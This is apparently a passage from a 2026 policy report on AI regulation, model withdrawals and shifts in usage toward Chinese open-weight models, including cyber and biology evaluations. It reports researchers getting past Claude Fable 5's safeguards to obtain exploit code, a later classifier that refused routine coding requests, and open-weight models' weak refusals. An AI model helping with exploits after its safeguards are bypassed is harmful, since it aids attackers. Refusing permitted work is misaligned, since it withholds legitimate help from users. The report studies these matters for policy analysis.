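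Ramp's data help explain how so many tokens could move when so few companies did. The median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). A 90% saving is worth about $15 a month per employee to the median business and over $9,000 to a typical business in the top 1%. A few heavy users can therefore change the token totals a great deal. Decisions by a small number of large customers may partly explain why the Databricks figure quadrupled in four months.

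Most of the businesses in Ramp's data kept paying American developers. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceX's AI business, which makes Grok, grew fastest, from about 4% of businesses to 6.3% in a month.

### Chatbots and downloads

These sources contain little information about people who use chatbots. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot websites. They found that visits to the Chinese sites rose 460% in two months around the release of DeepSeek's R1, but that American services still received about 93% of all visits in August 2025.

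DeepSeek gained visitors without taking them from other Chinese chatbots, whose traffic kept growing. Total visits to all the services more than tripled between April 2024 and August 2025, so many of the visitors were probably new to chatbots. The figures predate the surge on OpenRouter and exclude people who use a Chinese model inside another company's product. The Conversable Economist (2026) notes that they also exclude organisations that download a model and run it themselves.

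Activity on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, fills part of that gap. By March 2026, developers there had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than for any other family, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. That count reflects strong interest among developers but doesn't measure how many people use the models. Many derived models have hardly any users, while a single download can supply a product with millions of users. Nathan Lambert, who tracks open-weight models for his newsletter Interconnects, calls existing measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026).

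### Open-weight models from outside China

American and European companies also publish weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, including versions that can run on consumer graphics cards. Google offers the small Gemma models. Nvidia publishes Nemotron models for companies that build agents, and releases the training data and methods for some of these models. Taboga compares these releases to Microsoft's decision to support Linux, since a company can give away one layer of a product and earn money from the layers around it.

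The supply of open-weight models grew in late 2026. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, The Next Web reported. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models.

A customer who switches from Claude to Ergo or Mistral Large 4 moves from a closed model to an open-weight one, but the new model's developer may still be regulated. Amazon and Mistral both signed the EU's code of practice, and the AI Act's safety duties apply to their open-weight models above the compute threshold. Reports that count every open-weight token as a move to a less-tested model therefore overstate the problem.

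Western open-weight models have lost share to Chinese ones. In Aubakirova and colleagues' 2025 OpenRouter data, Western models were still used slightly more than Chinese ones. By September 2026, Meta's Llama, the most popular Western family in the Menlo survey, received only 7% of American companies' spending on open-weight models. Nolan writes that recent American releases have generally not matched Kimi K3's size or its appeal to developers.

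National labels also obscure some use of Chinese models. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson-1 model by adapting Qwen, and uses it for document reviews that previously ran on Claude. Harvey, the legal AI company, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Lawyers who use either product are customers of a Western company, and a survey might easily record them that way. Both companies do their own training and testing, so the models are not tested only by their original Chinese developers.

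### Why customers chose them

Nearly every company that has explained its decision mentions cost first, as Lindy did. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and moved routine work such as code review and document summaries off OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026).

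Costs became more pressing as companies adopted agents, which call a model repeatedly as they work. On OpenRouter, agent traffic overtook human traffic in early February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models. American companies' use of Chinese models passed 30% that month. The timing does not prove that agents caused the change, but a company whose token use multiplies has a reason to look for cheaper tokens. Several American developers also moved away from flat-rate subscriptions around that time, according to Digital Today, so heavy users lost some of their discounts.

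Customers were also choosing the American companies' cheaper models over their more expensive ones. In July, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's businesses bought from Anthropic. Kharazian concluded that most businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. OpenAI responded by cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic by launching Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

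Open-weight models had to be capable as well as cheap to attract users. On September 1, 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but Artificial Analysis produced the scores.

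Some companies want weights that they can alter or keep on their own machines. According to 观察者网, the Menlo report gives this control as one reason for the growth of open-weight models. But only 10% of the AI developers Menlo studied trained existing models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, so this training cannot account for most of the growth. Control over data may matter to more companies, since they can run a model privately without changing it.

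These explanations are also biased. Executives can boast to reporters about cutting costs, but they are less likely to volunteer that a model kept refusing their company's requests. Individuals who switched to avoid safeguards have even less reason to say so.

### Whether regulation contributed

Few of the rules in this debate were in force when the shift began. Chinese open-weight models reached almost 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in some weeks of 2025, before any of the American frontier laws took effect. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties when the four American companies' share fell to 23% in July 2026.

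SB 53 fits the timing better because it took effect in January 2026, about five weeks before American companies' use of Chinese models passed 30%. But even at ten times the estimated compliance cost, the surcharge calculated earlier would be tiny compared with the 97% gap between the input prices of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5.

Park gives government a larger role, arguing that companies' use of Chinese models exposes a "structural contradiction" in the federal government's control over access to American ones. That may describe the summer of 2026, when the government intervened in the release of leading models, but it cannot explain why use of Chinese models had already passed 30% in February.

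The spending data also count against regulation as the main cause. Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all covered developers, increased their combined share of company spending on AI from 50% to 69% in the year to September 2026. They should have lost share if duties had driven customers away. Regulation could still have caused small losses that rapid growth concealed, and none of these data sets has a comparison group of similar companies without the rules.

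A comparison with Europe might help show whether rules push users to these models, because European companies have lived with the AI Act's duties for longer, but good figures are scarce. In July, Chinese models handled a little over 60% of all OpenRouter traffic and 58% of American companies' traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Since more than half the platform's use in 2025 came from outside the United States, customers elsewhere probably used Chinese models only slightly more than Americans did. But those customers include people in Asia and Africa as well as Europe, so the figures could easily hide a difference between Europe and America.

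The timing argument is weaker for the autumn. European enforcement began in August, American companies signed new voluntary commitments in September, and the open-weight share in the Databricks index rose throughout. But prices were also cut and new Chinese models were released in the same months, and the usage figures are not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

Even if regulation did not cause the shift, customers affected by a future rule would have a better alternative than they had in 2025. Suppose a developer with 10% of OpenRouter's tokens loses some customers. Under the logit formula used earlier, with July's shares, about 86% of the departing use (77 ÷ 90) would go to models outside the four American companies' closed ranges. In the earlier example, which used 2025 shares, 37.5% went to open-weight or Chinese models. The two groups of models are not identical, but the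 increase is large.

The result is very different when weighted by spending. Anthropic had 55% of American companies' spending on developer interfaces, and all providers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had about 5%. If customers leaving Anthropic divided their spending in proportion to those shares, only 11% (5 ÷ 45) would go to providers other than OpenAI and Google. The OpenRouter figure may be a better guide to what someone running thousands of cheap agents would do, and the spending figure to what a company that pays for the strongest model would do.

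Many of the heaviest users have also done the work needed to switch models. Coinbase's engineers reach their models through an internal gateway, so the company can move much of their work to another model by changing the default. Chinese models may become even easier to access. In August, Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 on their cloud services, according to Nolan. If they host it, their customers could try it without finding a new supplier.

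## What users did when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn

Long-run usage figures cannot isolate the effect of any one rule, but the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 has an exact date. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's launch, a government order led Anthropic to switch off what was then its best public model for everyone until July 1. Most of the evidence suggests that users switched to other Claude models, but no published data track individual users across different companies' models.

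### The order and the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to approved organisations that defend computer systems. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22 and would then have to buy usage credits.

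At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

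The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new in treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and in treating use of the model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

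The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same tasks, weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but if its tests were sound, anyone who wanted this help could have got it from a model the order did not cover.

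On June 26, the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. That arrangement was due to end on July 7, but Anthropic extended it to July 19, according to the blogger Simon Willison (2026).

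### What 297 programmers used instead

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) has the most detailed record of what users did. Hua, a researcher at Harvard, used the suspension as a natural experiment to study whether programmers finish more work with a model that scores higher on tests. The data also show which models the programmers turned to.

Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub propose changes to a project by submitting a pull request. Anthropic's Claude Code can add a line naming the model that helped. Hua found 297 programmers who had submitted work labelled Fable 5 during the model's first three days, and followed their submissions until mid-July.

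While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the group's Claude-labelled submissions named it. During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% named it.

Opus 4.8 was the easiest replacement because it ran in the same tool, came from the same company and cost half as much. The programmers seem to have lost little by using it. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of submissions accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. Acceptance is a crude measure of quality, because over 90% of submissions were accepted anyway and programmers nearly always accepted their own. But the programmers also kept up their usual pace of about five submissions per person per day.

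That result weakens one reason for leaving Anthropic, since people who can do the same work with Opus 4.8 don't urgently need a rival's best model. It also suggests that some of them could have done that work with a cheaper model from another company.

The 26.9% figure understates the return to Fable 5. After July 1, another 33.7% of the group's Claude-labelled submissions named no model, most of them from one programmer who used a custom label. Among the submissions that did name a model, about 41% named Fable 5 (26.9 ÷ 66.3). The period also included the July 4 holiday, the new limit on subscribers and the launch of Claude Sonnet 5, so it is a poor test of how many people wanted Fable 5 back.

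Price probably mattered too. In July, businesses using Ramp's expense cards spent 28% of their money for Anthropic's models on Opus 4.8 and about 8% on Fable 5, according to figures quoted by Willison. Many customers who could have gone back to Fable 5 kept paying for a cheaper Anthropic model.

### Work without a Claude label

Hua's percentages cover only submissions that carry a Claude label. Submissions written with GPT or GLM, or by a person alone, have no such label. During the suspension, the labelled share of all the group's submissions fell from 16.5% to 6.7%, which could mean that many programmers had moved to other companies' models.

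The labelled share can be split into Fable 5 and everything else by multiplying it by the percentages above.

| Share of all submissions by the group | Before launch | Fable 5 available | Fable 5 suspended | Fable 5 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a Claude label | 6.7% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Labelled Fable 5 | – | 13.6% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Other Claude labels | 6.7% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 5.9% |

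Labelled use of Claude returned to its level before the launch. If a large part of the group had abandoned Claude, the share would probably have fallen below 6.7%.

The launch days are a misleading baseline. Hua selected these programmers because each had labelled at least one submission as Fable 5's work in those three days, which guarantees an unusually high labelled share for that period. They were also trying out a new model, and Hua's totals imply that they each averaged about ten submissions a day, twice their normal rate.

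Still, more than 93% of the group's work during the suspension had no label. Of the 253 programmers active then, only 84 produced any labelled work. Much of the unlabelled work may also have come from Claude. Hua checked a separate sample of accepted submissions whose underlying code records named a Claude model. Only 1% of them also named it in the description, where the study looked for labels. The unlabelled work mixes Claude's, other models' and people's own in unknown proportions. The group could have shifted a tenth of its work to a Chinese model without the shift appearing in these figures, so they cannot be used to calculate a diversion ratio between Anthropic and its rivals.

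### Traffic on OpenRouter and other platforms

Platforms that sell many companies' models can fill part of this gap. *Quantitative Analysis*, a practitioner's post on yage.ai, estimates each company's share of OpenRouter traffic in June by counting prompt tokens, the text that users send to a model. It attributes most of Anthropic's lost share to the GLM models of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

The last column below recalculates GLM's share from daily figures in the same post.

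| Week | All traffic | Anthropic's traffic | Anthropic's share | GLM's share, as published | GLM's share, from daily figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% | 0% | 1.8% |
| June 9–15 | 29 | 6.0 | 20.7% | 0% | 1.3% |
| June 16–22 | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% | 4.7% | over 7% |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 5.6 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 7.2% |

*Traffic in trillions of prompt tokens.*

The published baseline of zero for GLM cannot be right, because the older GLM-5.1 was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, according to the same post. The weekly table seems to leave GLM-5.1 out, since GLM's shares for the last two weeks roughly match the daily figures for the new GLM-5.2 alone. The table probably leaves out other models too, because the eight companies listed add up to 99.8% of traffic in the first week, which leaves almost nothing for Moonshot, Alibaba or xAI. Anthropic's share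 may also exclude less popular versions of Claude.

Even on the published figures, Anthropic's loss was modest. Its share fell by 3.1 percentage points from the launch week to the end of June, but the launch had added 1.6 of those points. In the last week of June, with Fable 5 still unavailable, Anthropic handled over a fifth more tokens than in the week before the launch.

Anthropic's lost usage would also account for only about a sixth of GLM's growth, even if all of it had gone to GLM. From the launch week to the end of June, GLM's weekly usage rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens, while Anthropic's fell by about 0.3 trillion.

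The daily figures suggest that the release of GLM-5.2 raised GLM's traffic more than the order did. On June 13, 14 and 15, the first three full days without Fable 5, people used GLM less than they had in early June. Its traffic jumped on June 16, when GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter. The order may still have added to interest in GLM-5.2, since people who missed Fable 5 had little reason to try the older GLM-5.1.

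Two other sources confirm that GLM-5.2 became popular. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts Zhipu's traffic at around 570 billion tokens a day, compared with about 330 billion in the yage.ai post. Sacra's figure for DeepSeek is about three times the post's, so the two sets of figures evidently cover different things or different weeks. Daily use of GLM-5.2 on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold between June 16 and the end of the month, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Neither source identifies which models the new users had used before.

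Vercel's spending figures suggest that any expensive work customers took away from Anthropic went mostly to OpenAI, another covered developer, rather than to open-weight models. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Open-weight models had 29% of the tokens in June but under 4% of the spending. Vercel reported that Anthropic's share was back at 65% in July. However, these are monthly totals, and Anthropic's share had also been around 61% in April, so the June dip could be an ordinary fluctuation.

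Businesses kept buying from Anthropic. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that 43.5% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid the company in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news article reposted on the Link mailing list, attributed slower revenue growth in June largely to the order but said growth had since recovered.

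Some customers took the episode as a warning. Developers and executives told The Information that they felt burned when they lost Fable 5 after building apps on it. The publication reported growing interest in open-weight models, which it attributed partly to rising costs. Its example, Coinbase, was trying to limit its spending.

### Other reasons for the changes

Zhipu's timing makes the order's effect look larger than it was. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that the company began offering GLM-5.2 to some customers on June 13, one day after the order. Training a model of that size takes longer than a day, so Zhipu must have been preparing the release already. A strong coding model at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price would have attracted many users even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

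Fable 5 was available too briefly for most companies to come to depend on it. Its use on Vercel's gateway grew quickly, reaching 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 within four days, but few companies can test a model and rebuild a product around it in that time. Most customers still had their old arrangements and could return to them. A company that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have lost much more, and might have searched more widely for a replacement.

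Customers could also expect the model to return, because Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible. Lindy spent weeks testing DeepSeek on real users, so a company that started similar work on June 13 might not have finished by July 1, when Claude Fable 5 became available again.

Anthropic had already planned to remove Fable 5 from subscribers' plans on June 23. Even if the model had stayed available, subscribers would have had to pay extra for it during the last eight days of the suspension, and some would have gone back to Opus 4.8 for that reason alone.

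The strongest American alternative was also hard to get, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners. People who wanted a better model than Opus 4.8 therefore had fewer covered models to choose from than usual, which should have favoured Chinese developers.

### How a ban differs from a duty to test

A developer can keep selling a model while complying with a duty to test or report, but Fable 5's customers lost the product in one evening. If most of the labelled work stayed with Anthropic even after such an abrupt withdrawal, a reporting duty should cause very few users to switch developers.

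That comparison does not set a firm upper limit on switching, because the order covered only two models and customers could choose another Claude model instead. A law such as SB 53 applies to all of a developer's models above the threshold. If a rule made all of those models noticeably worse, customers could not avoid the effect by switching models within the same company. Such a rule would also last for years, giving customers time to finish the testing they could not complete in 19 days.

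The weeks after July 1 more closely resemble conditions under a duty to prevent misuse. Customers could use Fable 5 again, but Anthropic had made it more restrictive to satisfy the government, and it mistakenly refused more routine programming requests. Hua's group used it much less than before, though the price, the limit on subscribers and the experience of working with Opus 4.8 could each explain part of the fall. Anthropic also sent requests blocked by the classifier to Opus 4.8, so programmers still got an answer and had less reason to look for one elsewhere.

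The order was also harder to anticipate than a statute. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had published no criteria that Anthropic could have checked before the launch, whereas SB 53 and the AI Act define in advance which models they cover and what developers must do.

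Clearer rules might therefore reduce the risk of losing access. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the government has to improvise with export controls because Congress has given it no framework for regulating AI. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Customers could still lose access unexpectedly under a statute with broad emergency powers, so the benefit would depend on how narrowly lawmakers wrote it.

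### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An earlier government order also made a popular model unavailable. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared GitHub users in Italy, who lost ChatGPT altogether, with users in other European countries. Hua cites the study because the overall output of experienced Italian developers did not change. Both studies suggest that experienced programmers can cope with suddenly losing an AI tool, although Hua's group still had Opus 4.8.

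*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examined how Italians responded to the block. Coding output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and Tor use indicated that more people were getting round the block with tools that make a user appear to be in another country.

Italians who got around the block on ChatGPT kept using it, so the ban did not push them towards a less-tested model. Fable 5's users could not do the same, because Anthropic had disabled the model everywhere. Workarounds matter most when a product is missing from only one territory, as when a developer launches late in Europe. In those cases, some people who seem to lack access to a model will still be using it.

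Italians also had few good alternatives in the spring of 2023, while a programmer in June 2026 could choose among several strong open-weight models. The Italian response is therefore a poor guide to how many people would switch models today.

### How foreign governments and companies reacted

Outside the United States, the order raised doubts about relying on American AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the French president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Fortune that companies and governments would explore foreign models, such as those from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere and "capable Chinese open-source models", until Washington explained how it would assess frontier models (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door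 open for open-source AI*).

Zhipu used the US order to promote GLM-5.2. It said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and its shares rose by over 30% in a day. The launch of a strong model could have raised the share price even without the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat Zhipu's release as one of three responses to the order. In the other two, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. The order may explain the marketing, but Zhipu's and Rio's models appeared within days of it and must already have been in development. Fugu is a small model that coordinates others, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. Its protection from export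 controls would depend on which models it coordinates.

Not all Asian governments turned to China. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and Sung Kim, founder of the Korean start-up Upstage, responded to the order by calling for as much self-reliance as possible. Japan suggested it might use OpenAI, another American supplier, to strengthen its cyber defences. Gordon also reports that institutions in about 15 countries had access to Mythos through Anthropic's early-access programme, so some of these governments had lost a defensive tool they were already using.

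These reactions are much stronger evidence about trust than about which models people used. Zhipu, Sakana and Upstage all sell alternatives to American models, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, published the claim that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources", but the usage data from June do not separate those customers from Americans. Chinese models were already leading on OpenRouter before the order.

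A loss of trust can still change decisions long before it appears in usage data. The company in the earlier example put the annual chance of a sudden withdrawal at 2%, which gave an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the events of June led it to raise that estimate to 10%, the expected loss would be $50,000, and it would have a good reason to pay for a tested backup even if it kept sending all its work to Claude.

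Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a backup based on Chinese weights has its own political risk, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models. Copies that customers had already downloaded would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of GPS. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal deliberately. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

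## Whether the alternatives are easier to misuse

Switching endangers other people only if someone can do more harm with the new model than with the old one. That depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards stop it from helping with an attack. A model may be too weak to do much damage even if its developer never tested it. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but do not remove it, so a carefully tested model may still become dangerous as soon as its developer publishes the weights.

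In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still several months behind the best closed ones at hacking. But the open-weight models had much weaker safeguards, so a criminal could get more help from them than from a stronger closed model that refused.

### What developers test and publish

Safety practices vary widely, and not only between American and Chinese companies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that there was no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish. Meta had a safety framework but released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against it. France's Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type in. One company could therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

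Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, became more open about risks during 2026. When it released GLM-5.2 in June, it published no results on hacking or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. In August, Zhipu warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published hacking scores and worked with vetted security partners during the delay.

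Three Zhipu employees later helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It advises developers to set stricter limits for models they plan to publish, since they can do little about misuse afterwards. Zhipu has not yet had to apply this advice to a new flagship model.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep lasting control over their strongest hacking models by requiring organisations to register to use them, whereas Zhipu's restrictions ended after two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu's 2025 revenue of $105 million was also too low for SB 53 to require it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, however much computing it used.

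Open weights make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and published its assessment about three weeks after the release. It needed non-public versions of closed models to measure what those models could do without their usual filters. A popular open-weight model may therefore receive more outside testing than a closed one, but much of that testing comes too late to affect the release. Testers also cannot keep up with the fine-tuned copies. Qwen alone has over 100,000.

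### How well Kimi K3 could hack

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, but far behind the leading American models.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. K3 earned 32% of the available points, which does not mean it completed a third of the attacks. It never reached the most severe outcome.

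In the other test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% |
| Most severe outcome on ExploitBench | – | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
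| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

*The 57% is the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in CAISI's earlier report, which gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%.*

The closed models ran without the service-level safeguards that their publicly sold versions have, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. The results therefore compare the models' abilities, not how much help an attacker would get from each. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

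K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can take over a small, poorly defended network if someone gives it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed, since the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. Real campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so ordinary security measures still prevent many of them.

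### GLM-5.3 and the jump in hacking ability

GLM-5.3 overtook K3 within weeks. Zhipu reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company used a different test set-up from the two governments, so the score is only roughly comparable with K3's 32%.

Outside tests also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported in November. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese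 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox with about $1,000 of computing (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The $1,000 does not include the researchers' expertise, which a novice would lack.

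*GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's description of the model, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and adds that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. A threshold based on training compute could easily miss such a change. Testing before release could catch it if the developer repeats the tests after each round of training.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

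A common way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to count the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to match its score. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on separate hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated network. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

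In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined several hacking tests into one index for Epoch AI and estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted those months back from October, when GLM-5.3 was about two months old. It may therefore have been only four or five months behind at its release, so the gap had not necessarily grown since AISI's estimate.

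Estimates of open-weight models' lag in general ability are often shorter. Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found that the leading open-weight model in December was about three months behind.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
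|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |

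The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro has two figures. Raschka compares only models the public can use, so the developers' unreleased models could be further ahead. The lag is about twice as long for customers who want an American open-weight model.

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that protect computer systems. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About four months later, Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues judged to have similarly strong abilities. A duty that slowed closed developers but not Zhipu could leave defenders with less time.

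### Biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons than on hacking. CAISI put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and to American models with their normal safeguards on. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Someone who switched from Claude to another Chinese model might therefore find even weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2's.

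The biology test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. So a detailed wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure, even though it might hinder someone trying to make a pathogen.

CAISI's general science tests suggest that the difference in knowledge is small. On difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. The gap was larger on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21% and the other two scored around 40%. If the science results carry over to dangerous biology, a person who switches would lose little knowledge and meet fewer refusals. But answering exam questions is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work, and the published results do not show how much real help any of these models would provide.

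### Why published weights are harder to control

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, check inputs and outputs with a separate classifier, look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, and ban the customer. It can also improve these safeguards after someone gets around them, or withdraw the model.

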